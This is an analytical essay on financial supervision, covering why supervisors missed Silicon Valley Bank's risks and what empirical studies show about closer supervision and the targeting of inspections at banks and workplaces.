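| Liquidity | 6 |
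| The board, internal audit and risk management | 3 |
| Lending and capital planning | 3 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Interest-rate modelling | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Seven of the 31 findings concerned the interest-rate and deposit risks that caused the bank to fail. These seven dealt with how the bank measured and managed those risks. Supervisors told it to improve its stress tests and its emergency funding plan, for example, but did not tell it to hold more cash or fewer long-dated bonds. They issued the interest-rate finding less than four months before the bank failed.

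The comparison with other banks needs some care because 24 of the findings date from after June 2021, when a new and larger team was examining the bank closely for the first time. Any bank might collect findings quickly in those conditions. But it is hard to see why supervisors rated the bank's liquidity as satisfactory in August 2022 when they had six findings on it.

### Too little attention

The simplest diagnosis is that Silicon Valley Bank had too few supervisors. The San Francisco Reserve Bank spent 7,919 hours on the firm in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, a fall of 13 percent, while the firm's assets rose by 63 percent. Hours per billion dollars of assets fell from 112 to 59.

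One cause was a scoring tool called Bank Exams Tailored to Risk (BETR), which sorts a bank's risks into low, moderate and high and suggests how many hours to spend on each. A Federal Reserve official told the Federal Reserve OIG that the tool's developers had designed it for banks with less than $10 billion in assets and had never tested it on regional banks. For 2020 it suggested 3,920 hours, including 2,880 for credit risk and 50 for liquidity. Examiners exceeded the total by 75 percent, but several interviewees thought they had to stay near the suggested number, and one called it "a detrimental handcuff".

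The pandemic made the problem worse. The Federal Reserve focused on banks that lent to hotels and restaurants, and classed Silicon Valley Bank as low risk because technology companies were doing well. As with Northern Rock, supervisors took the low estimate of risk as a reason not to check whether it was right.

Staff were also scarcer across the whole system. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew 37 percent, unadjusted for inflation, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell 3 percent. Industry assets per supervisor rose about 41 percent. The Federal Reserve's reviewers said it was difficult to measure how much this affected any one bank.

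Scarce attention explains 2020 much better than it explains 2022. Supervisors spent 24,719 hours on the bank in 2022, more than three times the 2019 figure, and hours per billion dollars of assets returned to 117. That December the team had only 15 of its planned 20 people, but it had far more time than the regional team ever had, and it still didn't press the bank on its bond losses.

### Attention to the wrong things

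Regional examiners looked mainly at the bank's financial results, which were excellent, and treated its weak risk management as a minor flaw. In 2021, just before its finances began to deteriorate, the bank moved to the large-bank examiners, who looked mainly at risk management and paid less attention to the finances. The bank therefore needed more scrutiny of its risk management before the move and of its finances afterward.

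Both supervisory teams could see the interest-rate problem. The bank had been breaking its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, examiners saw this in three successive annual examinations and gave informal advice or none. In the regional portfolio, one examiner covered interest-rate risk and the bond portfolio, and sometimes liquidity as well, in two or three weeks. The new team considered a full examination of interest-rate risk in 2022 but postponed it until 2023 to examine governance first.

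Federal Reserve analysts also warned about the bank. In June 2022 a special report listed the banks with the largest hidden bond losses relative to their capital, and Silicon Valley Bank was larger than every bank ranked above it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. In February 2023 supervisory staff used the bank as an example in a briefing for the Federal Reserve's governors. The team in San Francisco had access to the analysts' reports but didn't change its plans.

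Silicon Valley Bank is good evidence for Bowman's argument that examiners spend too much effort on procedure. Nearly half of the examiners' open findings at the bank concerned technology and suppliers, but the danger was on its balance sheet.

### Slow to act

Supervisors saw many of the bank's faults but repeatedly stopped short of forcing it to correct them. In February 2021 they told its managers that they were preparing an enforcement agreement over technology faults, but then dropped it. The reviewers' interviews suggest that staff expected policymakers not to support the agreement. According to the inspector general, it needed a legal review in Washington, and officials chose to monitor the bank's progress instead.

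In July 2022 the bank began failing its own liquidity stress test. By the end of August it was about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days of stress. In October it changed the test's assumptions, which cut the requirement by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew of the change and planned to look at it in the next year's review. The reviewers concluded that the original shortfall broke a regulation and justified an order to fix it at once.

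The San Francisco Fed had the formal power to set ratings, but in practice it sought the consent of Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington, which slowed supervision. The same staff also graded the San Francisco Fed's supervision, so it had a reason to defer to them. They rated its regional programme "Strong" in 2020 and 2021 and its large-bank programme the same in 2022.

These problems were not new. In the closing chapter of its review, the Federal Reserve recalls that an unfinished 2009 report on the New York Fed had described delays caused by a culture of consensus. In 2011 the inspector general found that examiners of 35 failed banks had often identified the main risks but acted too late.

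The delay mattered because the remedy became more expensive. At the end of 2021, the bank would have lost roughly $1.6 billion by selling all its bonds. A year later it would have lost nearly $18 billion, more than its equity. The bank also removed its protection against rising rates between March and July 2022, while supervisors were still collecting evidence for the downgrade. By 2023 the obvious remedy was to sell bonds at a loss and raise capital, and the bank's announcement that it was doing so set off the run.

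### Looser rules

Barr's review also blames the 2018 law that let the Federal Reserve loosen its rules for mid-sized banks, and the 2019 rule that did so. It adds that supervisors felt pressure in those years to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. A month earlier, Kelleher (2023), writing for the advocacy group Better Markets, had made a stronger claim in *Federal Reserve Deregulation Caused the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*.

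By the review's own figures, the bank in February 2023 was about $14 billion short of the liquid assets it would have needed under the earlier rules, which required enough to survive a standard 30-day stress. Depositors withdrew or tried to withdraw $142 billion in two days, so another $14 billion would not have stopped them. The old rules would also have reduced the bank's reported capital by $1.9 billion, leaving it still above the required level. They might have helped more by making the bank behave differently years earlier, and by making it test whether it could turn its bonds into cash.

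The argument about stress tests is weaker. The Virginia Bankers Association points out that the tests used broad economic scenarios, which might well have missed this bank's particular risks, and that the 2018 law still left the Federal Reserve with general powers over unsafe banks. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, from the think tank American Action Forum, attributes the failure to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises rather than to the 2018 law. The rate rises did cause the bond losses, but most banks survived them.

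The evidence for a change in supervisory culture is weaker, because it comes mainly from interviews and there was no written policy. The blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the conclusions about culture the most interesting and the most nebulous. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) notes that the inspector general did not blame a softer culture, and warns against weakening banks' procedural protections on the basis of Barr's review. But the inspector general's interviewees described officials who feared seeming to apply large-bank standards too soon, a fear that resulted directly from the sharp line at $100 billion.

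### A run that nobody could stop

The run was much faster than any earlier one. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008, less than half of what Silicon Valley Bank lost in a single day. Supervisors could do little on 9 March, and the bank had made the situation harder by not testing its access to the Federal Reserve's emergency loans in 2022. Barr's reviewers thought better preparation would probably have made the failure more orderly without preventing it. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a policy group, focuses its recommendations on the run, proposing changes to emergency lending and deposit insurance.

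This diagnosis is right about March 2023, but it explains little about 2021, when the losses were small and supervisors had already found that the bank couldn't model its own deposits properly. The bank's directors and managers had the same chance to act and more information, and Barr's review lists their failure first.

### Growth triggers and earlier teams

A growth trigger is a rule that brings closer supervision when a firm grows quickly, whatever its size. A trigger of 30 percent growth in a year would have gone off for Silicon Valley Bank on its June 2020 figures, which it filed that August, ten months before the four-quarter average moved it to the large-bank portfolio. The industry grew by only 29 percent in the three years to the end of 2021, so a 30 percent trigger would normally pick out unusual banks. It would also pick out many that had only bought a competitor, and someone would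 have to check each one.

An official suggested to the inspector general that regional teams should be able to call in large-bank examiners earlier, for instance when a growing bank reaches $75 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank reached that size at the end of March 2020, 15 months before it formally became a large bank. If the large-bank examiners had started then and each later step had taken as long as it did, the first liquidity findings would have come in August 2020 and the downgrade in May 2021. By December 2021, the unfinished agreement would have been as far along as it was when the bank failed. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022. The pandemic would probably have disrupted this timetable, but gaining even a few months would have been valuable.

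Barr's reviewers suggested a "portfolio entrance exam" for fast-growing banks approaching a higher tier, along with a written plan for each move. They also raised the idea of requiring these banks to hold extra capital or cash, or limiting their activities, until their controls catch up. An entrance exam takes up supervisors' hours, while the burden of extra capital falls mostly on the bank, and the capital helps even if supervisors are slow. The ECB can already take over supervision of a growing bank before it meets the ordinary criteria, as it did with Revolut.

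The inspector general made seven recommendations. The Federal Reserve accepted all of them and promised to finish the work by the end of 2024. It agreed to review its regional supervision, including the use of BETR, to set expectations for how quickly a new team should form, and to make sure that surveillance warnings reached the relevant teams. An internal guide from December 2021 had said only that a team should form as promptly as possible.

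Some of the Federal Reserve's later changes could make a similar failure harder to prevent. Under its new standard for formal findings, some of the findings on Silicon Valley Bank's controls might have been only optional advice, because in August 2022 everyone involved in rating the bank agreed that its safety did not appear to be under threat. The stress-test shortfall would still have qualified as a formal finding because it broke a regulation.

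The new rating rule has a similar effect. In August 2022 the bank's parent company was graded Deficient-1 for governance and controls and satisfactory for capital and liquidity. It lost its "well managed" status because of the one deficient grade. Under the new rule it would have kept that status, although the bank's separate ratings would still have counted against the group.

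## What closer supervision changes: the evidence

Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisors spent extra hours on it in 2022. Its failure doesn't show whether those hours helped, because supervisors added them once the bank was already large and in poor shape. Economists face the same problem with every bank, and the useful studies separate the effect of supervision from the size and condition that prompted it.

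### Why closely watched banks look worse

Suppose close supervision halves a bank's chance of failing. One bank starts with an 8 percent chance, so supervisors watch it closely and bring the chance down to 4 percent. Another starts at 1 percent, and they leave it alone. Someone comparing the two might wrongly conclude that supervision does harm, because the closely watched bank is still four times as likely to fail.

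In a simple comparison of supervisory hours with results, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, 2020) found that banks that got more hours had more bad loans, less steady earnings and lower profits.

Studies can also overstate the benefits of supervision. Manela (2018), in slides titled *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, points out that a weak economy can make banks riskier and reduce supervision at the same time. Researchers could then blame reduced supervision for losses that the weak economy caused. On the other hand, examiners make banks admit to bad loans, so a bank can look worse after an examination only because its accounts have become more accurate.

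Researchers therefore look for banks that got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their condition, such as an old boundary or an office move.

### Large banks in small districts

The boundaries of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts have stayed the same since the system began, although banking has moved around the country. In 2014 a bank holding company with $15 billion in assets was the third largest in the St Louis district, while companies of that size ranked between sixth and tenth in the Atlanta district. Each district's managers concentrate on their own largest firms, so the company in St Louis could expect more supervision than one of the same size in Atlanta.

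Hirtle and colleagues used data from 1991 to 2014 to compare the five or so largest companies in each district with similar companies that ranked lower in other districts. They matched the companies on size, number of legal entities, share of local deposits and several other characteristics. Supervisors spent about twice as many hours on the higher-ranked companies.

The more closely supervised banks made about the same average profits as the others, but their profits varied 40 percent less over time. Their share of bad loans was about a quarter lower. By one estimate, 20 percent more supervisory hours makes profits 9 or 10 percent less volatile. To be as safe without the extra hours, a typical bank would need extra capital worth 1.5 to 2 percent of its assets.

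Most of the benefit came in bad years. Liberty Street Economics' *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020), a summary by the same research team, reports that the gaps were small in calm years and widened around the recessions of the early 1990s, 2001 and 2008. A supervisor that judged its programme after five good years could easily conclude that it had too many examiners.

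The evidence that closer supervision steadies earnings is stronger than the evidence that it affects bad loans. In estimates that allowed for differences between districts, the average gap in bad loans was no longer statistically significant, but the gap in earnings volatility was still significant.

The estimated effect of each hour also depends on how many extra hours the top companies got. An earlier version of the research, summarised by Liberty Street Economics (2016), put the difference at 15 to 50 percent. The model that Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend later fitted to Federal Reserve hours put it at 86 percent. If the lower figures are right, each extra hour achieved more than the later estimate implies.

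It is less clear what the extra supervisors did. The top companies didn't receive significantly more formal findings or worse ratings, and they were no more likely to have a risk committee. Supervisors may have got results through conversation, before a formal letter was needed. Or the largest bank in a quiet region may be more cautious for its own reasons, perhaps to protect a comfortable local business. The results held when the authors also matched companies on recent profits, growth and market value, but they accept that they can't completely rule out this explanation.

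### Examinations three months sooner

Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used a rule that lets healthy American banks below a size limit go 18 months between full examinations instead of 12. The limit was $250 million in assets from 1994 to 2006 and $500 million afterwards. Banks just below the limit waited on average 98 days longer between examinations than banks just above it. Because the limit moved, they could separate the effect of examinations from anything else that changes at a particular size.

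| Measure | Average bank | Effect of examining 100 days sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | About 12% | Up 1.68 percentage points |
| Bad loans, share of all loans | About 1% | Down 0.64 points |
| Loans written off, share of all loans | About 0.4% | Down 0.09 points |
| Money set aside for losses, share of all loans | About 0.4% | Down 0.16 points |

The banks' interest income hardly changed, so the extra profit seems to have come from avoiding losses. A simple comparison that ignored the size limit showed almost no effect of examinations on any of these measures, as one would expect if supervisors visit weaker banks more often.

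The estimated effect on bad loans is hard to believe. It implies that examining a bank about three months sooner removes nearly two thirds of the average bank's bad loans, even though the sample included only well-rated, well-capitalised banks. The true effect is probably smaller, but its direction is plausible and consistent with the other measures.

The result also seems to conflict with Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend's estimate that extra hours do almost nothing for the soundest banks. But they studied severe stress, while Rezende and Wu studied ordinary loan losses. An examination can save a healthy bank from a few bad loans without changing its tiny chance of collapse. A supervisor that cares mainly about failures should probably give more weight to the estimate for severe stress.

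The study covers only small banks. Emmons (2012), a St Louis Fed economist who discussed an early version, wrote that it offered no evidence that would generalise to large American banks or other countries.

### When the supervisors leave

The most dramatic evidence comes from savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mostly made home loans. In the 1980s twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983 the one in Little Rock, Arkansas, moved to Dallas, officially for better transport links. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts in five states.

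Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment. Their 2018 draft, the source of the figures here, compares federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, which followed the same federal rules. The number of examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent, and many of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

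On average, the thrifts put an extra 3.5 to 5 percent of their assets into risky property loans and investments in that time, and the gap exceeded 7 percentage points by the end of 1985. The thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent more than others. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill. Without those items, the ratio fell by about one percentage point, at a time when the average American thrift had little capital to spare.

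Texas and Louisiana depended heavily on oil, so the oil economy could also have explained the result. But a comparison of thrifts in Arkansas and Missouri, neighbouring states that produced little oil, showed the same pattern, and dropping Texas from the sample made little difference. Commercial banks in the same district, which had other supervisors, did not move into risky property lending.

In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for an intensive six-week review of the district's thrifts, and the growth in risky lending stopped. Closer supervision may have caused this, but oil prices also collapsed in those months, which would have discouraged property lending in Texas whatever the supervisors did.

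The lapse raised the chance of failure by an estimated 5 percentage points, from a base of 26 percent, leading to roughly 24 extra failures that cost the insurance fund about $5.4 billion. This estimate is rougher than the others because it takes the link between risky assets and failure from thrifts in other districts. Failures in the district also cost more relative to the size of the thrift, partly because supervisors closed insolvent thrifts later.

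These numbers are probably the upper end of the damage a loss of supervision can do. The thrifts lost almost all of their supervisors at once, just after Congress had let thrifts into businesses they didn't understand, and their owners had little of their own money left to lose. A supervisor that cuts its staff by 10 percent should expect less than a tenth of this damage, because it can choose to drop the least important visits.

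Closing a field office is a milder shock, because the agency keeps supervising the bank from further away. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, followed banks after an American bank regulator closed the field offices that supervised them. Compared with similar banks at the same time and place, these banks paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more, all of which made them more likely to fail. In a 2017 summary, Gopalan and colleagues report that the effects were stronger where the closure lengthened the examiners' drive to the bank.

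Distance matters because examiners gather much of their soft information in person. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of having examiners nearby outweigh the danger that local examiners grow too friendly with the banks. They can't fully rule out that the agency closed the offices where it expected the least trouble, but if it did, the increase in risk afterwards would be more surprising.

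In *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage also found that banks lent more and took more risk after regulatory offices closed. Those banks had larger loan losses and more failures in the 2008 crisis. Nearby supervisors had been making banks set money aside for losses earlier and limiting large payouts to shareholders.

Weaker supervision may hurt shareholders. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* examines an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's off-site surveillance, which checks banks through the data they report. The affected banks' market value fell by 7 percent relative to the book value of their equity, and they manipulated their reported earnings more. They also seem to have spent more on internal audits to replace the lost checks, which suggests that supervisors do some work that owners would otherwise pay for.

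### Loans that banks would rather not report

A bank can hide a bad loan by lending the borrower enough to keep up the payments, a practice called evergreening. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, looked for it in Italy, where the central bank inspects banks without warning and chooses them in a way that is close to random. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as bad. Since an inspection can't suddenly make a borrower insolvent, the banks had probably been underreporting their bad loans.

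Lending by the inspected banks then fell for a time. According to the summary of the paper's 2021 version, the fall was entirely in credit to underperforming firms, and the wider economy benefited. That makes sense if evergreening had been keeping weak firms going at the expense of their competitors.

Inspections raised reported bad loans in the Italian study, while extra attention lowered them in the American ones. This apparent conflict is probably due to timing. An inspection first exposes the bad loans a bank already has, and only later affects which new loans the bank makes.

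Software can have a similar effect. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) studied the Central Bank of Brazil's automated system for supervising banks. After the system prompted an intervention, banks revealed inconsistencies in their risk reports and cut credit to less creditworthy firms. No rule had changed, so the authors think the banks were responding to the feeling of being watched. This suggests that a supervisor can get some of the benefit of an inspection without sending anyone, at least when the fault shows up in data.

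Failure counts can mislead for a related reason. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used differences in supervisors' strictness during the 2008 financial crisis that were unrelated to the banks' condition. Stricter supervision made banks recognise more losses and made closure faster and more likely. A strict supervisor can therefore have more failures in a given year than a lenient one, even though the lenient one is letting larger losses build up. In contrast to the strictly supervised banks, thrifts in the Dallas district were closed late and at high cost.

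Correia and colleagues also find that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. If so, the hard part is often acting on a correct judgement, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank.

### The cost in lending

Earlier research mostly found that tougher supervision goes with slower loan growth or stricter lending standards. Hirtle and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in growth, but their evidence doesn't rule out a modest slowdown. The closely supervised companies grew slightly faster than their matches in a simple comparison, but about half a percentage point a year more slowly after allowing for differences between districts. A real slowdown of that size would leave a bank about 5 percent smaller after ten years, which would matter to its borrowers.

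The harm from strict supervision seems to depend on the state of the bank and of the economy. Correia and colleagues found that strictness during the crisis lowered the cost of failures to the deposit insurer but could also reduce credit. *Supervision Matters* (2026), an overview from a research conference at Columbia's public policy school, SIPA, describes the same trade-off. The reduction in credit would hurt borrowers most in a recession, when other banks are also lending less.

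Stricter supervision can increase lending. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz studied what happened after the United States abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and moved its banks to stricter supervisors. Those banks increased their lending to small businesses by about 10 percent on average. The increase came mainly from banks with plenty of capital and from those that changed how they were run. Strict supervision may help strong banks learn to lend better, though it forces weak ones to shrink or raise money.

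The Italian results also make it harder to judge the harm from supervision by counting lost loans. If the lost lending had been going to firms that couldn't repay it, not all of it should count as harm.

### Lending after the ECB took over

The start of ECB supervision in November 2014 let researchers compare significant banks with less significant ones before and after the change. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, found that the significant banks cut lending more than the others. They cut it to shrink their balance sheets and so raise their capital ratios.

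It is hard to tell how much of this came from closer supervision. The banks knew that a new supervisor was about to inspect their books, and many would have wanted to look strong. A one-off effort to pass that first inspection is weak evidence of how the same banks behave ten years later.

In *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019) used more detailed data from 15 European credit registers, which record individual loans. They found that ECB supervision reduced credit to risky firms but increased it to firms with no overdue loans, especially from banks working in countries under financial stress. They link part of the effect to the quality of national institutions, which fits the idea that a distant supervisor is freer to be strict with a country's favoured banks. The two studies are compatible, because total lending can fall while the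 remaining loans go to better borrowers.

In *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers*, Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer (2026) used data from a longer period, 2010 to 2021, and found that loan growth was steadier at banks under the ECB's supervision. This resembles the steadier earnings that Hirtle and colleagues found in the United States.

None of these studies isolates the effect of more intensive supervision, because the significant banks changed supervisor at the same time. Gopalan and colleagues found that banks took more risk when their supervisors moved further away. But the ECB seems to have made lending safer, even though it is further from most banks than their national supervisors are. Distance may have done less harm in Europe because the joint teams include national staff.

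### Staying small to avoid supervision

A threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it. If many banks did this, they would cluster just under each size threshold and leave a gap just above it. Rezende and Wu looked for such a cluster at the $250 million and $500 million thresholds in four different years and found no sign of one, so any effect on growth there was too small to detect.

American holding companies could also escape attention by moving to a district where they would rank lower. Hirtle and colleagues found that 353 companies were among the ten largest in their district at some point between 1991 and 2014, and that only five of them moved. Companies that do move generally do so because of a merger.

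Both results come from settings where banks have little to gain from avoiding supervision. A bank under the $500 million limit gained at most six extra months between examinations, and a bank can change district only by moving its headquarters. The test for clusters would also miss a bank that only slowed its growth as it approached the limit.

Banks gain more from staying below the higher thresholds, where supervision comes with stricter rules. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, studied 91 American bank holding companies from 2015 to early 2020, a period that includes the 2018 law loosening the rules for mid-sized banks. The large banks that benefited from the law became more profitable, spent less on compliance and took more risk. So a bank near one of those thresholds had a financial reason to stay below it, though the study doesn't show that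 any did, and Silicon Valley Bank grew past its threshold.

Even if banks did hold back their growth at the higher thresholds, they might be avoiding the capital and liquidity rules rather than the examiners. A supervisor could then reduce the problem by phasing in those rules, without giving up closer examination of growing firms.

### Mid-sized banks and giants

Most of these studies measure the effect of somewhat more or less attention at a small or mid-sized bank. Rezende and Wu studied examinations that came about three months sooner at banks with a few hundred million dollars in assets. Hirtle and colleagues studied roughly a doubling of supervisory hours at companies with less than $100 billion. For changes of this size at such banks, the evidence fairly consistently favours closer supervision, and the likely downsides look modest outside a crisis.

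Hirtle and colleagues had to drop the very largest banks because there were no comparable banks to match them with, so the Federal Reserve can't use their results to judge whether a twentieth examiner at JPMorgan Chase would achieve anything. The evidence from Little Rock is also a poor guide to small changes in a large team, because it comes from thrifts that lost nearly all their supervisors.

The studies also provide little evidence about rare disasters. Failures were so uncommon among the companies Hirtle and colleagues matched that the researchers had to use substitutes, such as bad loans and the volatility of earnings. Those are reasonable signs of ordinary risk, but they can miss dangers that build up while profits look good, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

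## Watching the many small firms: pooled supervision, sampling and predicted risk

The banks in these studies mostly got regular visits from examiners, but many smaller firms, such as the British credit unions without a named supervisor, don't. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, oversees about 8 million workplaces and has the staff to visit fewer than 1 percent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Supervisors cover firms like these with methods that need less staff time, each of which misses some problems. Most of the good experiments on these methods were done in factories and other workplaces rather than banks.

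### Data checks and complaints

The cheapest method is software that compares each firm's reported figures with its own past figures and those of similar firms, and flags anything unusual. It can find rapid growth or falling capital at hundreds of firms overnight, but it can't detect what a firm leaves out or makes up, so a bank like Greensill can look sound on paper.

Outside auditors can have the same problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some auditors systematically under-reported factories' pollution, and their readings bunched just below the legal limit, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that promotes impact evaluation. When researchers changed the auditors' incentives, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution. So a supervisor that relies on reported data should probably spend some of the hours it saves on checking the data.

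Complaints and whistleblowers can reveal things that no data return covers. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, surveyed staff at the four environmental regulators of the UK and Ireland, and many said they often noticed a change in risk only because someone had complained. But the public's reports can be inaccurate, and people complain about noise and smells that do little environmental damage. Complaints from depositors are also a poor guide to a bank's safety, since depositors can't see its loans. A tip from a loan officer, who can see them, is much more useful.

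### One team, many firms

A pooled team shares responsibility for a long list of firms. Suppose five supervisors, who each work 1,600 hours a year, cover 200 small banks, which gives them 40 hours for each bank. If ten troubled banks take up half the team's time, the other 190 get about 21 hours each, enough to read the flagged data and make some phone calls. The team can move its hours quickly and will notice when the same fault turns up at several banks, but it won't know any healthy bank well enough to judge its managers.

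How an agency divides work among its staff also affects how often it visits each firm. Black and Baldwin found that most of the environmental regulators they studied organised their staff by type of pollution, so different teams might visit the same farm several times a year.

A thematic review examines one subject at a sample of firms, much as the Federal Reserve's horizontal examinations do at large banks. Suppose that 60 of 600 small banks have no workable plan for a sudden loss of deposits. A random sample of 30 banks has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the 60. If three of the 30 have the fault, the supervisor knows only that the true share is probably between 2 and 27 percent. It doesn't know which other banks have the fault, but it can write to all 600 and tell them to check. A thematic review is therefore good at finding a weakness that many firms share, but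 it is unlikely to find a single firm that is in trouble for its own reasons.

### What a random inspection achieves

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator inspected randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected firms from the same industries and regions. Relative to the uninspected firms, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent.

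The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which makes injuries seem to rise. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, gave an example from the late 1980s, when OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping and the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled.

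The inspections did no visible harm to employment or payroll. The estimate for sales is much less precise, with a margin of error from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent. The study also falls a little short of a true trial. The regulator drew the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which firms had entered the draw and not been picked, so they had to find similar firms for comparison. The U.S. Department of Labor rated the study's evidence as moderate for that reason.

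A federal programme used a cleaner lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect. Each year OSHA collected injury figures from tens of thousands of workplaces in hazardous industries and listed the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates, plus a second list of about 7,000. If a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software chose among them at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared the workplaces the software picked with those it passed over. They estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. They value the prevented injuries at about $125,000, or 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

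The result the researchers had committed to in advance was weaker. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, an account by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that injuries fell by 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection over four years, which narrowly missed statistical significance. That figure is probably too low, because OSHA later inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that had lost the draw. Averaged over the four years, winners were only about 50 percentage points more likely than losers to have had their inspection. Winning the draw cut injuries by 3 percent, so a rough correction gives an effect of about 6 percent.

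The inspections look worthwhile even on the low figure. The researchers estimate that a serious injury costs about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 of them is worth roughly $43,000, and the inspection costs about $3,400.

### Choosing where to go

Johnson and colleagues also estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented if it had made the same number of inspections but chosen workplaces differently.

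| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, as a multiple of the actual programme |
|---|---|
| High injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery (the actual programme) | 1 |
| Worst injury record over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 |

Most of the gain comes from using the four-year record, which needs no machine learning. A single bad year is often bad luck, and a workplace that has just had one tends to improve whether or not an inspector comes. Conversable Economist suggests that regulators should look for simple rules like this one, which they can explain to the firms they visit. The prediction models also estimate the number of injuries, while OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker. Ranking by number of injuries favours large sites, where there is more harm to prevent,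 just as ranking by expected loss favours large banks.

OSHA never tried the other rules, so these are estimates of what would have happened, though fairly careful ones. The researchers trained their models on half of the workplaces in the lottery, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits. Models that used only data OSHA would have had at the time gave similar results. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, put the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injuries over the decade.

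We can learn little about very small firms from these results, because until 2009 OSHA collected these figures only from workplaces with at least 40 employees. Small employers are also less likely to report their injuries. Researchers writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, complained that targeting by injury rate sent OSHA to many firms that were following the rules, and missed firms that reported badly or had hazards that hadn't hurt anyone yet. A better algorithm trained on the same injury records won't find those hazards.

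A supervisor without good data can rely on its staff's judgement, which a trial in Gujarat suggests is quite valuable. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on 960 factories. The regulator inspected 479 of them as usual. For the other 481, the researchers paid for enough extra inspections to more than double the total, and inspectors did not choose where the extra ones went. According to the research network J-PAL, each of these 481 factories was due at least one inspection a year, with a two-thirds chance of another in each of the following three quarters.

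Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits turned up fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When the choice was theirs, inspectors visited half of the factories less than once a year, but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues calculate that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one, even though they found that the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted.

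### The most dangerous firm and the most useful visit

Dunmore Foundry, an invented factory, can expect ten serious injuries over the next five years. It has already fitted machine guards and trained its workers, and most of the remaining danger comes from handling molten metal, so an inspection would prevent only 5 percent of the injuries, or half an injury. Elm Packaging, also invented, can expect four. Its managers have never checked their machines, and an inspection would prevent 40 percent of the injuries, or 1.6. An inspector with one free day should go to Elm, even though Dunmore is the more dangerous place to work, because the visit would prevent more injuries.

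This choice doesn't arise in the simple model of supervisory hours, which assumes that an hour removes the same share of the danger at every firm. If an inspection cut injuries by 9 percent at both factories, it would prevent 0.9 at Dunmore and 0.36 at Elm, and it would be right to inspect Dunmore, the more dangerous one. So ranking firms by danger works well when supervision reduces danger by a similar share at each. That may be roughly true of OSHA's workplaces, since targeting by predicted benefit prevented barely more injuries than targeting by predicted danger. It may also be true of banks, if Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend are right that hours do the most good at the weakest ones.

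Responses can differ much more. Knittel and Stolper (2024), in *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, studied a programme that repeatedly nudged American households to save electricity. The average household saved 9 kilowatt-hours a month, but predicted savings ranged from about 1 to 33. Choosing households by predicted savings made the programme's net benefit three to five times as large.

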